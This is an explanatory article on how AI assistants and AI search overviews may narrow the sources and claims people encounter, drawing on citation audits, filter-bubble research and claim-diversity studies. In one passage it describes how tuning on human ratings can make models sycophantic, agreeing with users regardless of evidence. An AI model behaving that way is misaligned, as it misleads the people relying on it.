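# Epistemic containment: how AI assistants can narrow the information people receive

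## What does it mean for an AI system to confine what someone can find out?

Epistemic containment occurs when an AI system limits the information a person encounters, and the person has little chance of noticing or getting around the limit. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief. The concern has grown with AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in written prose, and with the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, observe that language models, the technology behind both, now curate the information people receive and often replace search. Researchers have not settled whether people end up knowing less as a result, and some evidence suggests that AI answers broaden what people see.

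Someone who asks a traditional search engine whether ibuprofen is safe during pregnancy gets a page of links, perhaps to a health service's advice, a manufacturer's leaflet, a news story about a regulator's warning and a forum thread. They see who published each page, and may be able to tell from the titles alone that some are more alarming than others. An AI assistant answers the same question in a few paragraphs. These may be clearer and more accurate than anything on the first page of links, but the searcher doesn't see which pages the assistant left out, or whether the ones it used agreed with one another.

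*Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* (Ozturkcan, 2026) starts from much the same case, a student looking up a health condition. Ozturkcan uses "zero-click AI" for systems that present a synthesised answer inside the platform, keep the reader there by default, and show no prominent source for their claims. The definition excludes assistants that print their sources beside their claims. Ozturkcan attributes the harms to design choices that companies could make differently.

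A page with several items on it can also reveal a conflict that one answer would not. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined Google's responses to 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. It compared the AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, with the Featured Snippet, a passage that Google lifts from a website. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Only someone who reads both has this reason to look further. The Featured Snippet, the older feature, was no safer by itself, since 7% of the snippets carried medical safeguards, compared with 11% of the Overviews.

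### The two conditions

An AI system contains someone when it reduces the range of information they receive and they are unlikely to notice or escape the reduction. Either condition can occur without the other. A hospital chatbot that says it covers only the drugs its pharmacy stocks gives a narrow view, but its users know to look elsewhere. An assistant might change its sources without telling anyone and still offer a wide range of material. Narrowing requires only a reduction in the range of sources, claims or viewpoints a person meets, compared with a stated baseline such as a page of search results. Whether an assistant counts as narrowing can therefore depend on the baseline chosen.

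People can rarely be said to be trapped by an AI system, since anyone can open another tab, but they may lack a reason to. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) describes people who try to revise their beliefs but are limited by their information environment, often without knowing it. Klonick and DiResta (2026) concede in *Invisible Source Skew* that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias have always chosen what to include, but a reader could see the source and, at least in principle, identify the institution behind the choice. As an example of a less visible choice, they cite an August 2026 report by the analytics company Promptwatch that the discussion site Reddit had fallen from a steady 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations to about 0.5%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, neither announced nor explained the change. The figures show that sourcing can change greatly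 without most users having any way to learn of it, though they do not show that the answers got worse.

"Epistemic containment" is not an established term in AI research. Linguists used it earlier for an unrelated subject, in the article *Epistemic Containment* (2003), which is about how words like "every" interact with words like "might". AI researchers use several related terms. Klonick and DiResta write about invisible source skew, the gradual effect of routine product decisions at AI companies. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, which could happen even to someone with plenty of sources. Another term comes from the title of *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of what AI search shows people.

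### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant produces an answer in several steps, and information can be lost at each one. The core is a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The model learns facts well when many pages repeat them. It learns facts poorly or not at all when they appear on only a few pages or in languages with little text in the collection, and anything newer than the collection is missing. For example, the collection may include the general advice on ibuprofen thousands of times but not last month's revision of it.

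Developers then tune the model on human ratings. Commonly, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. If raters prefer short, confident replies, the model will gradually drop some caveats. If they like being told they are right, it will drift towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Experimenters have since measured this tendency in models.

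A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally do not see. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, treats the system prompt as a record of standing constraints and the user's message as the current request. An instruction to avoid medical advice, or to favour certain publishers, therefore already applies when a user asks the ibuprofen question.

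Many assistants can also fetch documents before they answer, which engineers call retrieval. Retrieval fills in much of what training misses, especially recent events, but it also introduces new choices. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. "Ibuprofen pregnancy safety" and "ibuprofen third trimester" will return different pages. Klonick and DiResta point out that paywalls, blocks on automated readers and commercial deals then affect which pages the system can use. The user's own wording also matters. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns researchers that an assistant can carry their starting hypothesis into its searches and its ranking of sources, so that retrieval adds evidence without broadening the question.

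In the last step, synthesis, the model combines the documents and what it learned in training into one text. Five pages that disagree can become a sentence stating that ibuprofen is "generally not recommended", without saying who dissented or how the advice varies with the stage of pregnancy. *Epistemological Fault Lines* argues that finished answers that show no uncertainty or conflict leave the reader passive. This objection applies to one style of answer, since a model can also write that the sources conflict and name them. Links help too, but OpenAI cautions that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, so a reader cannot treat them as a full record of what went into the text.

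A user normally sees only the finished text and, through the links, some of the sources the system retrieved. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) worry about interfaces that combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation, because people judge a claim partly by tracking where it came from.

### Filter bubbles, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

People were worried about software choosing what they see before AI assistants existed. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser warned that personalisation on search engines and social media would leave every person in a separate "universe of information" with little common ground. Ranking algorithms would learn from people's past behaviour, show them more of what they liked and hide the rest, without people choosing this. AI assistants can also select information without the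 user's choice, but they can narrow what people see even when they give everyone the same answer.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* later distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which public debate had conflated. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while an echo chamber actively discredits outside voices so that its members distrust them. Filter bubbles are epistemic bubbles created by technology, but a neighbourhood of like-minded people forms one without it. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears about every exciting development in the New York art scene but could miss the country's slide into fascism. None of the professors is at fault, but the network lacks what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage-reliability,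 the completeness of the relevant testimony that reaches a person.

Coverage is also the right test in the ibuprofen case. An answer may fail because it leaves out the stage of pregnancy at which the advice changes, even if every sentence in it is true.

According to Nguyen, a person can leave an epistemic bubble by encountering the missing information, but a member of an echo chamber has already learned reasons to dismiss whatever comes from outside. On this account, an assistant's omissions look mostly like a bubble. They would come closer to an echo chamber if users trusted the assistant so much more than other sources that they gave little weight to a web page contradicting it.

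### What happened to the filter bubble

Pariser's prediction has found little support in data. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) gave several hundred volunteers a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They scored each news site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans), and then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

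| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google's results showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap between the news Google showed to opposing partisans was comparable to the gap between The Washington Post and The New York Times. Partisans saw much the same news in their search results but chose differently from it. Differences in their search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap in what Google showed them.

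The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, also found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. It estimated that 6% to 8% of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. Search engines and social media generally led to slightly more diverse news use, partly because people use few news sources on their own. The median person in the UK used two a week offline and one online, so an unfamiliar outlet in a list of results added variety.

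Social media feeds do lean towards the like-minded, but changing them had less effect on polarisation than many expected. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment with 23,377 US Facebook users around the 2020 election. According to Dartmouth, Nyhan's college, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the content in ordinary feeds and 36.2% in altered feeds, while content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Polarisation did not measurably fall. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built filter bubbles on YouTube in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, and these also had limited effects, at least in the short term.

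The filter bubble had a plausible mechanism and many people believed in it, but researchers who tried to measure it mostly failed to find it. Claims that retrieval or tuning narrows an assistant's answers should also be tested by measurement, however plausible the mechanism.

This reassurance may not fully apply to AI assistants, though. Robertson and colleagues could separate exposure, meaning what a results page showed people, from what people then opened, because the page left that choice to the reader. An assistant makes much of the choice before the reader sees anything. The earlier studies also measured the partisan slant of news sources and the polarisation of their readers, which is of little help in judging whether an answer about a medicine is complete. And search widened people's news diets by showing them unfamiliar outlets, which an assistant can do only if it keeps the unfamiliar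 material when it combines sources into an answer.

### Narrowing and useful selection

Every answer leaves out almost all the available information. Nguyen accepts that selection and exclusion are "not bad in and of themselves", given how many terrible sources there are. A better filter directs attention to what is relevant and reliable. If an assistant leaves out a forum post claiming that ibuprofen cannot harm a pregnancy because the poster's friend took it, the reader sees fewer claims but is better off.

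Philosophers disagree about how far this defence goes. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues, against recent work by Jennifer Lackey, Neil Levy and others, that epistemic bubbles are intrinsically problematic and that people in one should try to escape. The dispute is partly about definitions. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as having inadequate coverage, so a filter that removes only rubbish does not create one. Under a broader definition that includes any structure that leaves voices out, some bubbles are harmless.

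A workable test for AI answers is whether the missing item would have changed what a careful reader concluded or did, or would have shown that competent sources disagree. The stage of pregnancy passes this test, and the forum post does not. Applying the test requires judging the content, so counting sources or claims cannot establish whether a given narrowing did harm. The second condition of containment also remains when the selection is good, because a person who cannot see what an assistant leaves out cannot tell when it stops omitting rubbish and starts omitting a warning.

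### One person and many

An AI assistant can broaden the information each person receives while narrowing what a population receives as a whole. Suppose ten people search for information about ibuprofen, and each reads two pages that no one else in the group reads, for a total of twenty. If all ten instead ask an assistant that summarises the same five pages each time, each person's range rises from two pages to five, but the group's falls from twenty to five. Researchers would correctly find broadening if they studied individuals and narrowing if they studied the group. The narrowing matters because people correct one another, and they can do so only if someone has come across the missing fact.

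Omissions can also cascade, with one selection shaping the next. For example, an assistant might recommend paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, and the user might then ask about the dose and about brands without ever returning to what the first reply left out. On the technical side, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* describes how the system selects earlier messages and feeds them into later replies, including messages that are mistaken or that compress what a source contained. The user's beliefs can also affect one another. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes local offloading, in which taking a belief from an AI system affects only that belief or decision, from network-level offloading, in which it also affects surrounding beliefs.

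The effect spreads between people through published text. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, describe AI as producing, mediating and receiving information at once. A model learns from what people write, its answers shape what they write next, and later models learn from that. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, conclude that such loops can shrink the pool of ideas that people and AI systems draw on, and are already making ideas more alike. They add that the loops could also cause fragmentation, in which groups drift apart.

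A cascade across people also makes checking one source against another less reliable. If a parenting site, a friend and a second assistant all took their advice on ibuprofen from the same summary, their agreement adds little evidence that the advice is right, unless they had good reasons of their own for trusting the summary. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to a reader who reads a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident of the headline with every copy.

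## Which sources does an AI answer draw on, and which does it drop?

An AI system may fail to retrieve a relevant web page, retrieve it without citing it, or cite it but use almost none of its content. Readers can discover the third problem by opening the links and comparing them with the answer, but nothing on the screen shows the first two.

Some companies' programming interfaces return the searches that a model wrote and the pages those searches found, so researchers can see more than readers can. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used OpenAI's interface to put 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small ChatGPT model, and repeated the exercise 13 times. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited only pages that its own searches had returned.

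### Pages lost before the citations

The model rewrote each question as about four short queries, which kept 43% of the question's words. Of these queries, 28% named a brand that the user had not mentioned. Chen and Koudas also asked the model, with search turned off, which brands it would recommend for each question. It added a brand to its searches in 67% of cases when it had recommended that brand, and in 11% when it had not. A model's training can therefore influence its searches and put companies it learned little about at a disadvantage. The effect depends on the market. On questions about a niche kind of business software, only 3% of the queries named a brand, and the model picked up vendors' names from its first round of results.

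Of the pages that came back, 97% were not in Google's first 50 results for the same queries, although about half were from websites that Google did list.

The model then cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Relevance explains part of this difference, but order also has an effect of its own. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. A Gemini model from Google showed no such effect.

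An uncited page may still have influenced the answer. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes an analysis by Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, of 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts. ChatGPT cited about half of the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those that came through a dedicated Reddit source. Ahrefs infers that ChatGPT uses Reddit to gauge opinion but almost never credits it. This is plausible, though the data can't show whether the pages ChatGPT fetched shaped its answers. The overall citation rate is also far above the 3 in 26 that Chen and Koudas found, so the share of retrieved pages left uncited seems to vary a lot with the product or with how researchers count retrieval.

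AI companies decide how much outsiders can see of the sources their models consult. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. OpenAI's models showed almost no gap between pages visited and pages cited, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to trimmed logs. As evidence, they note that 7% of the links in those models' answers did not appear in the logs.

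### What five systems cited

*Answer Bubbles* is the broadest comparison of cited sources. It used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. Each question was put to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without web search, and to Google's AI Overviews, ordinary Google Search, and Perplexity's search service combined with the model Grok 4.1. GPT-4o-mini with search cited a median of three sources, while Google's first page listed nine or ten links. AI Overviews appeared for 57.8% of the questions and cited seven sources on average when they did.

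| | GPT with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Ordinary Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with at least one source | 97.0% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 99.8% |
| Different domains across all queries | 7,606 | 14,279 | 22,562 | 26,891 |
| Encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News sites | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

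The last three rows give shares of the cited domains. GPT with search relied heavily on encyclopedias and almost never cited a forum. It cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries. Google listed Wikipedia for 81%, but alongside eight or nine other links. GPT also cited the same sites more often, with roughly four and a half citations per different domain against fewer than four for Google, even though a shorter list of citations would normally contain fewer repeats.

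The audit compared the 100 domains that each system cited most. It measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of domains on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 25% between GPT with search and ordinary Google, meaning that about 40 of the 100 domains matched, and 24% between GPT with search and the Overviews. Between the Overviews and ordinary Google, it was 68%, or about 80 matching domains.

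The audit also measured tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". They made up 2.5% of the text from GPT without search, 1.5% with search (a 40% drop) and 1.0% in the Overviews (a 60% drop). In Perplexity's answers the share was 2.2%. The audit's conclusion that search removes caution while preserving confidence is only partly right, because words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, by about 30% in GPT with search and 50% in the Overviews. The Overviews also come from a different company's model, so search may not have caused their larger drop. And a model that has just looked up a date has less reason to write "perhaps". The audit compared hedging across answers, not between answers and their sources, so it doesn't show how many of the sources' caveats the answers left out.

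### How much of a cited page reaches the answer

For the third loss, *Answer Bubbles* used 1,100 queries per system and split each answer into single factual claims. A language model then estimated how likely it was that some passage on each cited page supported each claim. A page's coverage is the average of these estimates across all the claims in the answer, so a page with a coverage of 0.8 supports most of the answer.

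Equal coverage (EC) measures how far the K sources of one answer differ in this respect:

EC = (|p₁ − p̄| + |p₂ − p̄| + … + |pₖ − p̄|) / K

Here p₁ is the coverage of the first source, pₖ is the coverage of the last, and p̄ is the average across all sources. If three pages have coverages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and EC is 0.2. A score of zero means the answer reflects all its sources equally, so, despite the name, a higher score means less equal coverage. GPT with search averaged 0.164, the Overviews 0.177 and Perplexity 0.178. On the 338 queries where both GPT and Google gave a usable answer, the difference between their scores was no longer statistically significant. Uneven coverage can also reflect good judgement, as when an answer takes more from a regulator's page than from a forum thread.

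Coverage parity measures whether answers consistently use less of some kinds of page than others. It subtracts the average coverage in each answer from the coverage of each page cited there, then averages these differences over all pages of one kind. The final score is the average size of these gaps across kinds, but the gap for each kind is more informative. In AI Overviews, coverage of social media and forum pages was 22.1 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same answer, while coverage of Wikipedia pages was 5.4 points above it. An Overview may therefore cite a Reddit thread but use little of it, so its links suggest more variety than its text contains. GPT and Perplexity cited too few forum pages for a comparable figure.

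These gaps partly reflect the method, which scores each page by its best-matching passage and so gives long pages more chances of a match. Pages of under 200 words fell 13 to 18 points below average. Averaging over all of a page's passages instead, on a smaller sample, shrank that deficit to about a point or reversed it. The same scoring choice may partly explain the forum and Wikipedia gaps, since forum posts tend to be short and Wikipedia articles long. Reddit pages are also hard to collect automatically, and a thread the researchers captured only in part would look underused.

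The audit has other limits. GPT-4o-mini is old and small by the standards of 2026, the queries date from about 2018, and the Google searches all ran from one place in Illinois. The audit included no users, so the results show what the systems returned but not whether people noticed or believed it.

Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, measured the third loss with a different score, called influence here, which combines how often and how early an answer refers to a page with how much wording the two share. On 602 prompts, ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per answer, with an average influence of 0.27 out of 1. Google's AI answers cited 12 pages and Perplexity's 16, with an average influence of about 0.06. The two assistants that cited more pages used each one less, partly because a few paragraphs have less room for each of 16 pages than for each of 7.

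### Wider or narrower than a page of Google results?

Some audits found that AI answers cite a wider range of sites than Google's first page links to. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days and collected 7,583 Overviews. The 100 most common sites accounted for 57% of the Overviews' citations but 72% of the first-page links. Nearly 30% of the domains that the Overviews cited did not appear on the first page for the same query. Platforms that carry ordinary users' material, such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, supplied 14% of the Overviews' citations and 50% of the first-page links.

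Xu and colleagues also scored the sites' credibility from 0 to 1. The Overviews' sources averaged 0.73 and the full first page of results 0.61, but the first three links scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. The cited pages did not support 11% of the Overviews' claims, though the true rate could be as low as about 5% because the researchers could not check social media pages.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were outside Google's top 10 results and 27% were outside its top 100. These additional sources did not bring in more topics. Five AI systems covered between 71% and 78% of the concepts the researchers identified for each query, and ordinary Google search covered 78%. On the queries where the systems agreed least, which were often ambiguous, Google covered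 67% and AI Overviews covered 55%. The comparison may understate Google's coverage, since it counted only the titles and snippets on the results page. It also does not measure how much the answers' claims vary within a topic.

AI systems also differ in how heavily they concentrate their citations on a few sites. One measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single site gets nearly all of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four systems, found coefficients ranging from 0.49 for Microsoft's Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found 0.90 for the Chinese search engine Baidu, where one domain supplied 27% of the sources. Google's AI answers to Chinese queries scored 0.50, so language alone does not explain Baidu's concentration. *News Source Citing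 Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier audits of ordinary search in which a small number of popular outlets also dominated the news results.

Moving from Google's links to its AI answers may change a person's sources no more than moving to Bing would. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sources in the Overviews and the ordinary results had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18. The similarity between the Overviews and Gemini was only 0.11, though both are Google products. On a second measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top results, Google and its Overviews scored 0.23 on the full set of queries, while Google and Bing scored only 0.14 on a sample of 100.

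### The same question asked twice

The sources cited in AI answers vary more between runs than those in ordinary search results. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same query twice at the same moment, the two lists of sources had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an overlap of 45% for ordinary Google and 18% for AI Overviews. For the small ChatGPT model that Chen and Koudas tested, two runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages.

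An answer's conclusion can also change when the same question is asked again. Kirsten and colleagues collected questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The first AI Overview on Soria began with "No", and the next, five minutes later, began with "Yes". Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of answers changed category over five minutes, even though the researchers minimised randomness in the models that allowed it.

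This variation makes it harder to judge narrowing from a single run. It also means that people collectively receive answers drawn from more sources than one run per query would suggest. But each person normally sees one answer, and nothing in it indicates that a second attempt might have used other pages or reached the opposite conclusion.

### Sites that block AI systems and sites that charge them

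Publishers can also narrow the sources an AI answer draws on by blocking the use of their sites. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated readers not to visit some or all of its pages. If the file blocks Google-Extended, Google promises not to train future Gemini models on the site or use it as a source for Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews but that Gemini never cited. All of them blocked Google-Extended, so Google was respecting their wishes.

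Google states that this setting does not affect AI Overviews. Yet Grossman and colleagues found that the Overviews cited blocking sites less often than ordinary Search did, even after adjusting for each site's popularity and subject. The cause is unclear. A publisher could be certain of keeping its pages out of the Overviews only by using controls that also affected its listing in ordinary Search.

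Other publishers sell access. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit struck deals with both OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth about $60 to $70 million. Such deals may influence which outlets readers see. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) describes an Ahrefs study of at least 2.4 million US ChatGPT answers a month. Among the 200 most-cited domains, the share of citations going to outlets with OpenAI licences rose from 7.5% in March 2026 to 15.8% in July, then fell to 12.5% by late September. OpenAI may be favouring its partners, but easier technical access to their pages could produce the same rise.

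AI answers may reduce the sources available. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* reports that Reddit's executives have discussed whether to renew the company's deal with Google, now that Google increasingly answers questions on its own page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic* reports that Reddit's chief executive blames Google's AI features for a fall in visits, and that this fall played a large part in the company's plan to require users to log in. That requirement could hide the forum from ordinary searchers as well as from AI assistants.

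### How outsiders noticed the fall in Reddit citations

Reddit's licence with OpenAI did not guarantee that ChatGPT would keep citing it at the same rate. Klonick and DiResta report in the legal publication *Lawfare* that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025, and that its stock market value fell by more than a tenth along with it. No public explanation followed, so analysts looked for one. At about the same time, Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. If OpenAI bought Google results from an outside supplier, ChatGPT would have lost the lower-ranked ones, where Reddit threads often appear. The marketing company Semrush doubted that this explained the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI might also have deliberately rebalanced its sources.

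Promptwatch, an analytics company that tracks AI citations for clients who want to appear in them, revealed the second fall, in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026) had used the same kind of tracking to show that ChatGPT began citing fewer sources per answer around a model release in March.

Promptwatch's daily records showed that the August fall came in two steps, with Reddit's share dropping from above 3% to the mid-2% range on 8 August and then below 1% on 14 August. Promptwatch also monitors the background searches that ChatGPT runs, and the proportion restricted to one named website rose from 0.37% to 16.8% on 8 August. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* argues that this change, which many outlets took as the explanation, fits the first step but came six days before the larger one. Promptwatch called the figure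 provisional and could not rule out a fault in its data collection.

Other outsiders tested rival explanations for the fall in Reddit citations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked for a new instruction against Reddit in ChatGPT's hidden system prompt, but found no relevant change in the leaked copies he checked. Another theory was that ChatGPT takes its results from Bing, which had stopped listing Reddit for many commercial searches. A search captured in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* is evidence against this. ChatGPT retrieved 48 Reddit threads for a query on which Bing listed none, and six of the answer's eight citations went to Reddit. Four days earlier, on the same account, it had retrieved 84 Reddit threads for a different query and cited none. Two searches are only anecdotes, but they show that ChatGPT could still reach Reddit after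 the fall, and that at least some of the loss occurred between retrieval and citation.

The Ahrefs study later confirmed the decline with separate data and showed that it extended beyond Reddit. Infobae reports that ChatGPT cited Reddit in about one in five answers in March 2026 and one in 43 by late September. Wikipedia fell from one in seven to one in 35. PubMed, a US government database of medical research, rose from 64th to 4th among the most-cited domains, and the US Food and Drug Administration entered the list in 8th place. This is probably an improvement for someone asking about ibuprofen in pregnancy, but someone who wants to know how other patients coped with a treatment may have lost the most useful source.

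## Do chatbots repeat a smaller range of claims than the web offers?

Chatbots repeat a smaller range of claims than the web offers, according to the first systematic measurement, though newer models have closed much of the gap. Audits of citations cannot settle the question, because ten cited pages may all make the same point. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues instead counted the claims that chatbots made.

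### Counting claims

Wright and colleagues tested 27 language models released between late 2022 and August 2025: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and several generations of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Of the 155 topics they chose, 30 were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and most of the others were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War. They inserted each topic into 200 prompt templates like "write me an essay about [topic]". They gave each model every prompt twice, once alone and once with passages from Google results, which produced 1.7 million responses.

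A language model then split the responses into 70 million single claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Two claims matched only if each implied the other. Simpler methods, which score how similar two sentences are, can't do this, because they give "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial a similarity of 0.94 out of 1.

The program still made mistakes when it grouped claims. In a check of claims it had left out of a group, about 14% belonged there. These mistakes make every source look more varied than it is, and the effect may be larger for the web if web authors phrase the same fact in more ways than chatbots do.

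Counting the groups would treat a claim that appears once like a claim that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists apply to species. It gives the number of equally common claims that would have the same variety as the claims observed:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i, and Σ means adding up over the groups. Suppose a chatbot makes four different claims about ibuprofen in pregnancy. One accounts for 70% of everything it writes on the subject, and the other three account for 10% each.

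- For the common claim, 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.250.
- For each rare claim, 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.230, which makes −0.691 for all three.
- The sum is about −0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6.

The chatbot therefore makes about 2.6 effective claims out of 4. If each claim had a share of 25%, the result would be 4. Scores are easy to compare because a model that scores twice as high is twice as varied.

The last step corrects for how much of each source's range the sample has revealed. Two hundred answers from a repetitive model may contain nearly everything it would ever claim, while two hundred from a varied model leave many rare claims unseen. Comparing them directly would flatter the repetitive one. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the share of a source's output that falls into groups the sample already contains:

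C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In this formula, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. A sample of 100 claims with 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two has a coverage of about 0.80, so roughly one in five further claims would be new. For each topic, the researchers randomly discarded claims from the models with higher coverage until every model's coverage matched the lowest.

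### Search against 27 models

The baseline was the text of up to 40 Google results from a search for each topic's name. It contained more effective claims per topic than any model produced.

| Source | Effective claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Search is 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5 (3,110 versus 2,621). The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, reported that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. The correct figure is about 16%, because 2,621 is 84% of 3,110. The true gap is probably larger, since the search sample often had lower coverage than the models' samples and nothing could be discarded to equalize coverage.

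The comparison with GPT-5 is also the most favorable one for chatbots. The average model working from memory reached less than a third of the search figure, and retrieval raised that average to about half. However, these averages include models from 2022 and 2023, and variety has risen over time in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year earlier. Models newer than GPT-5 may match the search baseline, but the study does not include any.

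Larger models produced less varied claims. Compared with medium-sized models, those with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored about 186 effective claims lower, and those with 8 billion or fewer scored about 219 higher. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material, but they did not test this. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

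The models' claims reflected English-language accounts more than local ones. For eight countries, the researchers compared what the models wrote from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles for five countries, and from the local-language articles for none. All the prompts were in English, so a Brazilian who asks in Portuguese might get a different mix. Retrieval added the most variety for countries whose search results were themselves varied, and the researchers collected those results from the US region.

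These figures measure the range of claims open to a large group, not what one person sees in one answer. GPT-5's score pools its responses to 200 prompts on each topic. The search score pools up to 40 pages, totaling roughly half a million words and word fragments, which is more than most people would read about K-pop or the Berlin Wall before forming a view. A single answer could still contain more claims than the one or two pages a person would otherwise have read.

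### What appears by default and what appears on request

A model may also be able to give many more answers than it normally does. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar measured this difference in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), using questions for which they could list valid answers. For one set, they asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a physicist or a poet, in six formats ranging from a biography to a poem. Each model answered each prompt 100 times.

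Asked 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking every time. In 6,000 responses about physicists, the ten models together named 70 of the 1,077 people on Wikipedia's list, or about 6%. They named 2% of the listed composers and 24% of the listed women philosophers.

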